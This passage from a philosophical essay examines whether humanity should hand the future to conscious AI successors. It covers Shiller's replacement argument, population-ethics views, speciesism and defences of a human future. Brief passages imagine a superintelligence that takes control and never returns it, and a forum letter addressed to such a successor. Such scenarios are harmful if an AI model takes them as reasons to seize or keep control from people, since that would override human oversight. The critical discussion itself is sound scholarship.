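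We can't tell which machines are conscious by talking to them. Suppose someone thinks a machine is equally likely to be conscious or not, and tests it by asking about its inner life. Suppose also that 95% of conscious machines would pass this test, and that 90% of unconscious ones would too, because they were trained on human writing about feelings. If the machine passes, the chance that it is conscious rises from 50% to only about 51%. A better test would have to look inside the machine for whatever produces consciousness, and scientists don't agree on what that is.

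Even if we correctly judged that artificial successors were conscious, they might not stay conscious, because they would keep redesigning themselves. If each redesign had a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanently ending their consciousness, they would more likely than not have lost it after a thousand redesigns.

### Can the choice be reversed?

Uncertainty about consciousness would matter less if people could reverse a handover of power. Humans who keep control can still hand it over later, but a superintelligence that has taken control may never give it back. Bentham's Bulldog compares handover to representative democracy, in which people also let others decide for them, but voters can dismiss their representatives at the next election.

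To illustrate the value of waiting with invented numbers, suppose a human future is worth 10, a future of conscious successors 100 and a future of unconscious ones nothing, and that each kind of successor is equally likely. Handing over at once is worth 50 on average. Waiting until someone finds out whether the successors are conscious, and handing over only if they are, is worth 55 on average, so waiting is better unless the delay destroys more than about 9% of the value. Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that the part of the universe humanity could ever affect shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, so a century of research would put about one fifty-millionth of it out of reach.

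The calculation holds only if waiting will reveal whether the successors would be conscious. If nobody ever finds out, staying human is worth 10 and the gamble is still worth 50, so someone who accepts these values should hand over even if the chance of consciousness were only 11%. Many people would refuse to stake everyone's lives at those odds, and they would probably say that the living have rights that such averages don't measure. The calculation also assumes that humanity can safely wait. A war might kill everyone first, or a government might lock in its own values permanently. Bentham's Bulldog worries that acting to prevent an early handover could mean that it never happens.

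Partial handover is easier to reverse. A city could let an AI run its buses for five years and then vote on whether to continue. But once everyone who knew how to run the buses had retired, the city would have no real choice but to continue. People might gradually lose influence over a whole economy in the same way.

If humans died out, their successors might still be able to bring them back. *Epistle to the Successor*, a forum post addressed to a future superintelligence, asks it to spare the biosphere and keep its options open, since it will later know much more. The post warns that resurrecting humanity would probably take a lot of resources, and that the resurrected humans would trust the successor less. They would also be different people from the ones who had died. The successor alone would decide whether to bring humans back, and if they had misjudged it so badly that they would want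 to return, it might well see no reason to do so.

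## Does population ethics favour replacing humanity with better-off minds?

Suppose engineers could build artificial minds that were certainly conscious and had better lives than humans. Whether these minds should replace humanity is partly a question for population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), gives the best-known argument that humanity should. Step by step, it runs:

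1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, creativity and the ability to love.
2. It will be fairly easy to build them without human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
3. Resources are limited, and the land, energy and effort that keep humans alive would produce more welfare if they supported such minds.
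4. Humanity could die out at little cost to the people alive at the time.
5. When people can greatly improve the welfare of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those future beings are.
6. So once such minds are possible, people should arrange for humanity to die out and leave its resources to them.

The proposal is milder than it sounds. Shiller rules out force and suicide, and imagines people having artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation being much smaller than the last. He thinks the last humans needn't be lonely, because they would have their artificial children for company. He also leaves couples free to have babies. He says replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent" thing to do, but not whether refusing would be wrong.

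These limits make the plan hard to carry out. Suppose 99% of people have only artificial children, while the other 1% have four biological children per couple. If their descendants do the same, the human population will return to its original size in about seven generations. Humanity would die out voluntarily only if almost everyone in each generation agreed to it.

### People who don't exist yet

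Step 5, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle, is the argument's main moral premise. He defends it using the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If a government burns all its coal, it changes which couples meet and when they conceive. Two centuries later, everyone alive is someone who wouldn't have existed if the government had saved the coal. Their lives are poorer than the lives of the people who would have existed instead, but still worth living, so the policy hasn't made any of them worse off. Most people think it was wrong anyway, and the problem is to explain why.

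The makers of artificial minds could face this problem all the time, because a small change in training might produce a different mind. Suppose a company can build either a contented mind or one whose constant anxiety makes it check its work. If it builds the anxious one, and that mind's life is just worth living, the mind can't complain that the company should have made it contented, because the contented mind would have been someone else.

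Shiller starts from the judgement that people shouldn't enrich themselves in ways that harm future generations far more than they benefit the present one, for instance by heating the climate. A different policy would produce different people, so the reason this is wrong can't be that it lowers any particular person's welfare. He infers that it is wrong because it means choosing a lower overall level of welfare when a higher one was available. But then people who could fill the future with happier minds and choose humans instead are doing the same thing. He adds that nearly every long-term policy does some harm as well as some good, so if only the harms counted, almost every such policy would be forbidden.

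This is a strong argument against anyone who worries about the climate of 2200 but thinks that improving life in 2200 is no concern of ours. But the climate case may have another explanation, which is that we owe future people decent lives but not the best possible ones. It would then be wrong to leave them a ruined planet, but not wrong to leave them ordinary human lives when somebody else could have had better ones. However, this view also permits people to squander resources as long as their descendants still have decent lives, and many people would object to that too.

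### Replies to Shiller

Shiller answers three objections. One is that imperfection gives life depth. He replies that humans are unlikely to have just the right amount of misery. Nobody teaches children to handle money badly so that they will appreciate being solvent later. If obstacles make a life better, the designers of artificial minds could include them, even gambling problems or bad luck in love.

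One objection is that humans could perfect themselves instead. He replies that building new minds will probably be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair, and that perfected humans would still need a lot of food and space. Another objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could be far more varied than we are, and that a token number of humans could live on in small communities. With this last point he concedes more than he seems to notice, because if small communities live on, humanity hasn't died out, and he is only making a claim about who should get most of the resources.

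Few philosophers have answered Shiller in print. In December 2024 PhilArchive's list of works citing his article had one entry, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’* (2024), though such lists miss many citations. She asks what people want when they want humanity to survive. If they want reason, art, science and flourishing to continue, machines could carry these on, and it is hard to say what is wrong with Shiller's plan. She prefers to define humanity as human bodies together with those abilities, and concludes that a future of intelligent machines without humans is no better than extinction.

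Finneron-Burns's definition implies that humanity would be gone, which Shiller never denied, but not that the world would be worse. Someone who thinks that billions of happy machines are no better than an empty planet must also hold that only human happiness counts. She supports this mainly by appealing to the kinship people feel with other humans.

The philosopher Timothy Murphy anticipated this conclusion a year before Shiller and treated it as an objection. As Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) recount in *Human Extinction and AI*, he was replying to Kraut, who had argued that the benefits of human life give us a reason to keep creating humans. Murphy replied that if the point of having descendants is to benefit them, the same reason may favour non-human descendants once they can enjoy greater goods.

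Shiller accepts that readers may reject one of his premises because they can't accept his conclusion. He thinks they have three options. They can deny that anyone could build artificial minds, or know that they had, though a scientific discovery might rule this out. They can insist that humans have some value that nothing else could have, though he thinks choosing naturalness as that value is ad hoc. Or they can deny that we owe much to future generations, which he calls an extreme view with few adherents. But many philosophers hold a weaker version of this view, that we needn't create happy beings.

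### Two worlds

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. A life at zero is neither good nor bad for whoever lives it, and higher numbers mean better lives.

- World A has 10 billion people now and 10 billion people later, all at 50.
- World B has the same 10 billion people now, but at 10, because they give up most of what they have to build their successors. There are no later humans. Instead there are 100 billion digital minds at 80.

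| View | What it counts | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | The sum of everyone's welfare, in billions | 1,000 | 8,100 |
| Average | Welfare per life | 50 | About 74 |
| Critical-level | The sum of how far each life is above or below 30, in billions | 400 | 4,800 |
| Person-affecting, in a simple form | The welfare of people now alive, in billions | 500 | 100 |

On the total view, the digital minds' gain of 8,000 far outweighs the present generation's loss of 400. The average view also favours World B, but because its lives are happier on average, not because there are more of them. Strangely, the average view implies that adding people with good lives can make World B worse. If another 10 billion people at 50 joined it and harmed nobody, the average would fall from about 74 to about 72, merely because the machines were happier.

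A critical-level view sets a bar above zero, here 30, and counts a life as an improvement only if its welfare is above that bar. The lives of the present generation in World B therefore lower that world's total, even though they are worth living. The digital minds are far above the bar, so World B again ranks higher.

Only the person-affecting view favours World A. On this view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, so failing to create happy beings wrongs nobody. The comparison therefore leaves out the later humans and the digital minds and includes only the 10 billion people who do much worse in World B.

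World B demands more of the present generation than Shiller does, because they lose four-fifths of their welfare and he asks only for small sacrifices. The difference matters on a compromise view that some philosophers favour, which says we needn't create anyone, but if we are going to create someone, we should prefer whoever would be better off. On one simple version, 10 billion of the digital minds count as substitutes for the 10 billion later humans, and the other 90 billion don't count for or against replacement. The substitutes are better off by 300 in total, which doesn't justify the present generation's loss of 400. But if people now alive had to drop only from 50 to 45, their total loss would be 50, and replacement would be better. So Shiller's plan might satisfy some people who reject the total view.

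The digital minds may also feel nothing, in which case they have no welfare to count. If they are conscious with probability q, the expected total in World B is 100 + 8,000q. This equals World A's 1,000 when q is 11.25%, so the total view favours replacing humanity even if there is an 88% chance that its successors feel nothing. With the critical level of 30, the break-even point is 12%. On the average view it is about 63%, because the average in World B falls to 10 if the digital minds feel nothing.

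They could also be conscious and miserable. If the minds are certain to be conscious, but will either all live at 80 or all live at −80, the total view favours World B only if the probability of the happy outcome is above about 56%. Shiller's second step assumes that the minds will not be miserable, but the people who study the question are less sure. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts and found no consensus on whether the welfare of digital minds will be positive on balance, although the answers leaned slightly that way. Optimists expected designers to aim for well-being, while pessimists thought that designers would neglect it or that training itself might involve suffering.

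### Is it good to make happy minds?

The person-affecting verdict rests on two common intuitions about having children. If a couple knew that their child would live in agony, they would have a strong reason not to conceive it, but hardly anyone thinks they would have a duty to conceive a child because it would be happy. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreation asymmetry. Jan Narveson, who did most to start the debate, wrote in 1973 that we favour "making people happy" but are "neutral about making happy people".

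Johann Frick explains the asymmetry by comparing welfare with promises. A woman who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but she has no reason to make promises so that she can keep them. Similarly, if we create someone, we have a reason to make sure that her life goes well, but we have no reason to create people so that more lives will go well. A company that makes a conscious AI therefore takes on a serious duty, which it can avoid by not making one. On Frick's account, the 8,000 that decides the case for World B is not a reason to choose it.

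Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar position from contractualism, roughly the theory that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People who will never be born can't reject anything. She concludes that extinction can be wrong because it brings existing people pain, early death or psychological trauma, but not because it prevents millions of births. The same reasoning applies to digital minds that nobody builds.

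This reasoning can be used against Shiller, but it doesn't give us a reason to continue humanity. Suppose that in a version of World A nobody has children, and the effort saved raises the welfare of everyone now alive from 50 to 51. If we count only those people, this version is better than World A, with a total welfare of 510 rather than 500. The asymmetry therefore removes one of the most obvious reasons for having a human future, along with the duty to make way for machines. Frick sees this and argues separately that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake.

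The asymmetry also gives odd results when some of the new lives might be miserable. Suppose 99 billion of the digital minds live at 80 and the other billion live at −80 because of a fault nobody could have found. On the total view, this outcome is worth 7,840 billion. Someone who counts the misery and ignores the happiness gets −80 billion, and must say that it would have been better to build none of them. The same reasoning implies that nobody should have babies, since a few babies always turn out to have terrible lives. Defenders of the asymmetry can let happy lives offset miserable ones without counting any further happiness as a benefit, but they would have to explain why, and the comparison with promises doesn't obviously do that.

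Elliott Thornley argues in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* (2024) that every version of the view has problems. Narrow versions compare outcomes only for particular individuals, which makes it hard to explain why the company shouldn't build the anxious mind instead of the calm one. Wide versions, like the compromise above, imply that it should build the calm one if it builds either. But suppose the company builds a mind in January whose life is barely worth living, then in June declines to build one whose life would be wonderful. Each decision looks permissible by itself, and together they produce the result that wide versions rule out when the company chooses between the two minds at once.

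To avoid this, the defender has to say that what the company may do in June depends on what it did in January, or give up one of the earlier judgements. Neither option seems fatal, since common sense often lets past choices matter. Someone who has already taken one of two jobs, for example, can't fairly turn up for the other. But either option makes the view less simple than the slogan about happy people suggests. Thornley concludes that governments should do more to prevent human extinction. That follows if future lives will be good, and on the total view it would hardly matter whose lives they were.

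### A trillion dull minds, or one ecstatic one

The total view also has problems, and digital minds make them worse. Parfit pointed out that, on this view, any population of very happy people is worse than some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. With humans it is a thought experiment, because people need food and housing, and the lives of so many people would probably not be worth living. Digital minds might be cheap enough to run that someone could create such a population.

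If World B's 100 billion minds were replaced with 10 trillion that each needed little hardware and had a welfare of 1, the total would rise from 8,100 to 10,100. So the reasoning that favours making way for happy machines would also favour replacing those machines with many more dull ones, if the dull ones produced more total welfare on the same hardware. This should make an admirer of Shiller who pictures wise, loving and good-humoured successors uneasy, because maximising the total doesn't guarantee that the successors stay that way.

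A critical level of 30 blocks the step, because each mind at welfare level 1 counts as −29. But it implies that a large enough number of people with mildly good lives, say at 20, is worse than a smaller number in torment. The average view also blocks the step, because average welfare would fall to about 1.

Another way out depends on how different the minds are from each other. *Replication Ethics* (2017) asks whether a second life almost identical to the first adds as much value. If lives barely worth living are bound to be similarly drab, and near-copies add little or no value, a trillion such lives may have little total value. The article treats any two human lives in the near future as too different for the question to arise, and warns against applying the idea to existing societies. But software can run as exact copies. If the 100 billion minds in World B were exact duplicates living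 the same life, and duplicates counted only once, they would add a single life at 80, and World B's total would fall from 8,100 to about 100.

If someone ran two copies of a mind in agony, stopping one of them would seem worth doing, which suggests that duplicates should not count only once.

Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much more happiness from everything than we do that utilitarians should give it all we have. *Replication Ethics* notes that discounting copies also favours this monster, because it is unique while we resemble one another. If one digital mind with a welfare of 8 trillion replaces the 100 billion in World B, the total is still 8,100 billion. But the average rises from about 74 to about 810, because far fewer individuals share the welfare, and with a critical level of 30 the sum rises from 4,800 billion to 7,800 billion. Many people who would consider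 making room for 100 billion happy strangers would refuse to make room for one utility monster, and none of these three ways of adding up welfare explains why.

### Are happy beings replaceable?

On the total view, only the sum of welfare matters, so it shouldn't matter who has it. Peter Singer applied this view to farming in *Practical Ethics* (1979). It implies that a farmer who painlessly kills a happy chicken and raises an equally happy one in its place has done no harm, apart from any effects on others. Singer accepted this for animals that have no idea of their own future. He thought that people are different because killing them frustrates their plans, and a new person's satisfactions don't make up for that. He later came to doubt that preferences could separate the two cases so clearly.

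Singer's restriction doesn't rule out Shiller's proposal, because it wouldn't kill anyone. The machines would replace humans who would otherwise have been born later, and who have no plans yet. But the total view would allow killing too. If the people of World A refused to make way, and killing them painlessly was the only way to get the digital minds, the total would be 8,000 if they were killed and 1,000 if they weren't, so the total view would favour killing them. Shiller forbids this, and he needs some principle about existing people's rights to do so.

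Artificial minds would be at least as replaceable as we are. A data centre could delete a mind halfway through its life, give the hardware to a newer version that was slightly happier per hour, and do the same again the next month. If the minds look forward to things, each deletion takes something from an individual who wanted to go on, even as total happiness keeps rising. Perhaps we never developed firm intuitions about such cases partly because human parents can't exchange a child for a better one. The designers of these minds might be tempted to remove the wish to go on living, so that none of them minded being deleted. That would answer Singer's worry about frustrated plans, but most people would find it chilling.

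### The scale of the future

World B is tiny compared with the futures that total-view writers consider. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom took the local supercluster of galaxies to contain about 10¹³ stars. He estimated that a computer built around each star could do 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. That is enough for 10³⁸ minds at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means about 10³⁸ fewer lives. Each figure could be wrong by several powers of ten and the total would still be overwhelming. Counting only biological humans, at ten billion per star, he estimated 10²³ fewer lives per century of delay.

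Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what is available, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Anyone who wants machine successors because so many could exist therefore has a powerful reason to make sure first that they would be conscious and happy. Someone who counts only people now alive has more reason to hurry, because new technology might arrive in time to extend her own life.

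In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets much more welfare out of resources than a human does. They argue that digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in several ways. Such minds could run much faster than a brain and so fit more experience into a day. They could cost less to keep alive. Their moods could be nearly always good, or their pleasures more intense than any human has felt. They could also reproduce as quickly as someone could copy a file.

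The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that fast copying doesn't belong on the list, since a mind doesn't get better at turning resources into its own welfare when there are many others like it. This is right, and it marks the difference between Nozick's monster and a large crowd. That difference doesn't matter on the total view, but it matters a lot to anyone who thinks claims should be compared one individual at a time.

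The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey mostly expected digital minds' capacity for welfare to come from large numbers of minds rather than from a few with enormous capacity. Their median forecast was that, if the first digital mind arrives by 2040, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of its arrival. Most doubted that minds with over a thousand times a human's capacity would make up much of the total in the first ten years. As Caviola and Saad acknowledge, the sample probably contains too many people who already thought digital minds were important.

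Large numbers don't always favour replacement, because they also mean that humans can be kept with a tiny share of the resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare three options: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. On the total view, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For humans, it might be over 90% as good as having everything themselves, because the economy would have grown so much. Someone who is unsure which view is right therefore has a very good reason to choose the split.

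Bostrom had made a similar suggestion on a grander scale in *Superintelligence* (2014). If pleasure is objectively the only good, a superintelligence that acted on this truth might turn everything, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure. He proposed leaving the Milky Way to humans and giving up the other hundred billion or so galaxies to maximising pleasure. Olle Häggström discusses the passage in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He writes that people who could decide such a machine's values would have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

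A strict believer in the total view can't fully endorse the bargain. The galaxy set aside for humanity is a tiny fraction of the whole, but it could support a vast number of happy minds, and on her view each of them matters as much as one of us. She would have to regard the preserve as a huge loss of possible happiness. She might still agree to it, for the sake of peace or because she isn't certain of her theory, and that is a good reason not to draw conclusions from the theory alone.

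Under coexistence, humans might treat the machines badly, a risk that replacement avoids. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that our treatment of animals is a bad sign for how we would treat minds we regarded mainly as tools. If humans kept 90 billion digital minds at a welfare level of −20, those minds' total welfare would be −1,800 billion. But this is a reason to treat the minds well or not make them, and either would be easier to arrange than humanity's extinction.

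### Happiness without evolution

Arguments from welfare and arguments from evolution can both lead to the replacement claim, but they favour quite different successors. Suppose 100 billion minds live on each of the two imaginary planets discussed earlier, with a welfare of 80 each on the happy planet that never changes and −10 each on the painful planet that never stops evolving. On the total view, the happy planet has a value of 8,000 billion, while each generation on the painful planet has a value of −1,000 billion, which is worse than an empty universe. On the process claim, the painful planet is better than the happy one.

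Supporters of the total view can value evolution as a means to happier minds. As long as nobody knows how to make the happiest possible mind, they have reason to keep trying new designs, and for a few centuries they might fund the same laboratories as Clément Vidal or Daniel Faggella. They would disagree with Vidal and Faggella once the laboratories succeeded, because any further mutation would be more likely to reduce a mind's happiness than to increase it. The total view would then favour correcting errors over trying new designs.

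Shiller's own remarks show how far apart the two positions are. In a footnote, he says a stronger thesis is about as plausible as his main one: people should replace all animal life on Earth, not just humanity, because wild animals suffer so much. That would end four billion years of natural evolution in favour of creatures designed to be content. He concedes that a planet of identical happy creatures would have lost something of value. But his remedy is for designers to produce more variety, and even a million excellent, varied designs could be a fixed set that never evolves further.

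People who hold the process claim could offer him a compromise in which the minds at 80 give up a little happiness so that evolution can continue. If each mind dropped to 79, total welfare would fall by 100 billion units, and many people would accept that loss for a world that still had surprises in it. But if the continuation of evolution is the highest good, they would also have to accept the loss if each mind dropped to 50, 10 or even −10.

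## Do we owe it to anyone that future generations be human?

Adding up welfare tends to favour whichever minds are happiest and need the fewest resources to run. People who dislike that result often say the future should belong to humans simply because they are human. Their opponents call this speciesism, which means giving a being's interests more or less weight solely because of its species.

In April 2026, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped found. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he said he had once asked Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Musk said Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a speciesist for caring more about humans. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) dates the conversation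 to 2015 and reports that Musk gave the insult as the reason OpenAI exists. This is only Musk's version, and he now runs a rival company. In earlier press accounts, Page described a milder future in which humans merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence compete.

If Page did call Musk a speciesist for this, he misused the word. About eight billion people want to go on living, and anyone who gives their interests the same weight as everyone else's has a very strong reason to object to their deaths. Musk would be a speciesist only if he gave less weight to machines with interests like ours just because they weren't human.

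Peter Singer made the charge of speciesism famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He argued that racism is wrong because it gives less weight to some people's interests than to the equal interests of others. He thought species was no better a reason than race for doing this, so a pig's pain matters as much as a similar pain in a human. By the same argument, if a machine could feel pain, its pain would count as much as ours.

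But this is a rule about how to treat beings that have interests, and doesn't tell anyone to create more of them. A couple who stop at two children aren't discounting the interests of a third. Singer's utilitarianism may well favour creating happy machines, but that follows from his wish to maximise welfare, not from his objection to speciesism.

### Williams and the aliens

The best-known defence of favouring humans is Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006. Williams starts by denying that the universe has a point of view. Nothing matters to the cosmos, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it. But humans are important to humans, and someone who gives them special attention needn't claim more than that. If he is right, people can't take the viewpoint of the universe, as Richard Sutton asks them to.

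Williams thinks that "it's a human being" is already a reason to help. Rescuers who hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building don't first ask how rational or self-aware those people are. Critics want to base the reason on qualities such as self-awareness, and Williams asks why those qualities matter. If they matter because we value them, the critics' reason has no better foundation than his, since we value human beings too. If they are better no matter who is judging, the critics are relying on a cosmic scale of importance after all.

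This puts the two sides on the same footing, but it doesn't show which is right. Both can start from what they care about, and one may still care about the wrong things, as racists do when they care about race.

Williams replies that racists have rarely treated race as a reason by itself, and that to justify themselves they made false claims about other people's intelligence or character. People who favour humans don't seem to need any such claims. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, discusses the bioethicist Julian Savulescu's objection that this difference is an accident, because a racist could drop the excuses and say that race was his whole reason. Grau answers that Williams was describing how people actually think, and that a fact about us can be fundamental even if it could have been otherwise. That may explain why people find it so hard to stop favouring humans. But Savulescu's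 honest racist would still be a racist, so Williams needs a better way to distinguish favouring humans from racism.

He does have one. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because they can speak for themselves and demand that he justify what he does. Other animals can't, so how we should treat them is the only question there could be. This is a good reply to someone who compares farmers with slave-owners, but it doesn't help much against successionists, because an artificial mind could demand a justification too. Language models can already argue about how people should treat them, although this doesn't show that they have any interests.

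Williams knew that creatures who could argue with us would make the problem harder. He imagines the arrival of aliens who are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities, because these cause conflict. He then supposes they conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Someone who trusts only universal principles might have to agree, and if she hesitated, she couldn't be sure it wasn't just prejudice. Williams thinks "Which side are you on?" is the only question left at this point.

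This is very close to the dispute over AI successionism, with aliens in place of machines. But people who oppose the aliens have more arguments than Williams allows. They can say that killing people who want to live is wrong, whoever does it, which is as universal a principle as any the aliens have. They need to appeal to loyalty to humanity only if the aliens won't hurt anyone and merely ask people to stop having children and leave them the planet.

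Williams also attacks the idea of an impartial observer who takes in all the suffering in the world equally, which some utilitarians use as a model for moral judgement. He thinks anyone who really did this, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu reply that the observer would take in everyone's happiness too. Grau defends Williams by comparing the observer with Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who refuses to create a happy world that depends on torturing one child to death. But people can use the idea of an impartial observer to check whom they have overlooked without trying to feel everybody's pain at once.

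### Superman

The American philosopher Shelly Kagan began to doubt Singer's argument while teaching it. In "What's Wrong with Speciesism?" (2016) he argues that Singer hasn't shown speciesism to be a mere prejudice. Singer relies on the intuition that the ability to feel is what matters, and a speciesist can reply that she has intuitions as well.

Kagan then argues that most people aren't speciesists anyway. *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a report of a lecture he gave, mentions the example of Superman, who comes from another planet. Nobody thinks Superman matters less because he isn't human. Kagan concludes that people care about persons, meaning roughly beings who are rational and self-aware. He calls this view personism.

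Some humans will never be persons in this sense because of severe brain damage, yet most people think they matter more than a dog. Kagan suggests that they count for more because they could have been persons, a view he calls modal personism. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2015), Singer replies that Kagan has misread his argument and that defenders of natural law have long held a similar view, which already has plenty of critics. In *On 'Modal Personism'*, McMahan points out that the view covers only beings that have lost the potential to become persons. He thinks that extending it to beings that still have this potential would have implausible implications about abortion and some animals. Machines could be a problem even for the narrower version. If training could turn a neural network into a person, then a network ruined by a fault before it became one might count for more than a healthy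 dog.

Kagan's view is useful to people who favour humans over animals but not over machines, because an artificial mind that was a person would have the same standing as Superman. But equal standing doesn't settle who should inherit the Earth. Someone could treat Superman as her equal in every way and still not want ten billion people from Krypton to live here instead of her great-grandchildren.

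### Loyalty

A simpler defence of a human future rests on attachment to humanity, not on a claim that humans are better than anyone else. Someone who loves her family wouldn't agree to have them killed or sterilised so that cleverer, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she can refuse without proving that her family is better. In the same way, she may want humanity to continue because it is hers. She can even admit that an impartial theory of value would give no reason to insist on flesh and blood. She can also accept that humans may slowly turn into something else, if each generation grows out of the last and is content with the next.

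People should resist many of their natural preferences. They should resist the urge to hurt their rivals, for example, because it harms others. Whether they should also resist preferring humanity depends on whether that preference harms anyone. Asking this is also the best way to tell whether the argument would license racism.

A Basque couple who hope for Basque-speaking grandchildren aren't doing anything wrong. They would be if they tried to stop their Spanish-speaking neighbours from having children, because the neighbours exist and want children. Someone who is loyal to humanity and refuses to build artificial successors is more like the couple with their hopes, since minds that nobody has built can't be harmed. (On the total view her refusal might still be wrong, because of all the happiness it would prevent.)

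Loyalty to humanity is a good reason not to create successors, but it justifies much less once conscious machines exist. It is a bad reason to mistreat them. A law that forbade them to own property or refuse work, just because they weren't human, would look a lot like the laws that racists have passed.

Loyalty also depends on who counts as one of us, and this can change. Savulescu imagines people discovering that half of their neighbours are made of silicon instead of carbon. He expects they wouldn't much mind, and infers that species doesn't matter to them. Grau thinks they would still regard the neighbours as human in the everyday sense, which has little to do with chemistry. I suspect Grau is right, but if so, artificial minds that had lived among us for several generations might count as human in that sense too.

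Someone who adds up welfare would need more than a mild preference for humans to reject replacement. In the example of Worlds A and B, they would have to count human welfare almost nine times as much as machine welfare to rank the human world higher. It makes more sense to treat loyalty as a limit on how much people have to give up for strangers, just as parents don't have to give away their children's dinner whenever someone else is hungrier.

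### Jonas and the duty that there be a humanity

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that continuing humanity was a duty, not just a preference. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that older moral theories could assume there would always be people, but that modern technology had made this uncertain. He concluded that our first duty is to make sure humanity has a future.

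Jonas thought we owe it to the "idea of Man" that future generations be human. He didn't think we owe it to future people, because someone who doesn't exist has no right to be born. Humans are the only beings we know of who can take responsibility for anything. If they disappeared, responsibility would disappear too, and Jonas thought that someone who takes responsibility seriously can't be indifferent to that.

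It isn't clear why she can't. A doctor who takes illness seriously would be delighted if nobody needed doctors. Jonas tries to fill the gap by arguing that living things strive to stay alive, so nature contains purposes, and that a world with purposes is better than one without. This faces the is-ought problem, as Mautner's similar argument does.

Even if Jonas is right, and what matters is that somebody can take responsibility, a machine that kept its promises and felt answerable for its mistakes would seem to be enough. Jonas would probably have disagreed. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) he argued that an organism has to keep replacing the matter it is made of or die, so its own existence is at stake in everything it does. He thought machines had no such stake. But engineers might one day build an artificial creature that had to maintain itself in the same way, and then his reason for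 excluding it would be much weaker.

Jonas also has a rule about gambling that counts more directly against successionism. He says nobody may bet the existence of humanity on the hope of something better, and that when forecasts conflict, people should give more weight to the worse one. This would forbid handing the world to machines that had only an 11% chance of being conscious, even if doing so had a higher expected value. The rule is less useful when every option carries some risk of extinction, as may be the case if people could also die out because they refused to build something that would have saved them.

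### Why we need people to come after us

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a reason that has more to do with ourselves. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. In another version, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early, but everyone has become infertile.

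Scheffler expects that people would lose interest in much of what they now do. There would be little point in looking for a cure for cancer that might take 50 years to find. He thinks that writing a novel or studying history might also come to seem pointless, although people can enjoy both right away. Most people find their lives worthwhile even though they know they will die, so he concludes that, in some ways, it matters more to us that strangers are born after our deaths than that we ourselves survive.

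Scheffler presents this as a conjecture about psychology, and there would no doubt be exceptions, such as people who went on playing tennis. He also has to explain why nobody is upset that humanity will die out eventually, as it surely will. In Woody Allen's *Annie Hall*, the boy Alvy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding, and the audience laughs at him. Apparently people need humanity to last for a good while after they die, but not forever, which is much less than Clément Vidal wanted.

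Now suppose that everyone is infertile but artificial minds will carry on. The cancer researcher's work would still be pointless if the machines couldn't get cancer. A mathematician might feel better, but not if the machines could find her theorem in seconds without her help. A novelist would want readers who knew what it was like to be jealous or afraid of dying. A rabbi would want successors who could believe and keep the law. So artificial heirs would keep some of our projects worthwhile and not others, depending on how much of human life they shared. If they felt nothing, they would probably save very few. Most writers, for example, wouldn't find much comfort in machines that merely preserved their books.

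Scheffler's argument also depends on what people happen to care about. For someone like Daniel Faggella, whose main project is to bring about a greater mind, a future with only humans might be the depressing one.

### Keeping what we have

In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen defends a kind of conservatism. He argues that when something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep it even if we could replace it with something somewhat better. He would hate to lose his old eraser, which is dingy and no longer round, even if he could have a new one. That attachment is personal, but Cohen thinks the point holds more widely. For example, nobody should scrape the paint off a good picture to reuse the canvas for a slightly better one.

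Of these arguments, this one most directly answers Derek Shiller's proposal that humanity should make way for happier minds. Cohen's demand is to keep what we already have, so artificial heirs can't satisfy it by being wonderful. But Shiller doesn't propose to destroy anyone who exists, so a defender of humanity has to say that the valuable thing is humanity as a whole, which exists now and can continue only if new people are born. That seems reasonable, since people who want to save a language reason in much the same way about something that exists today but will die unless children learn it.

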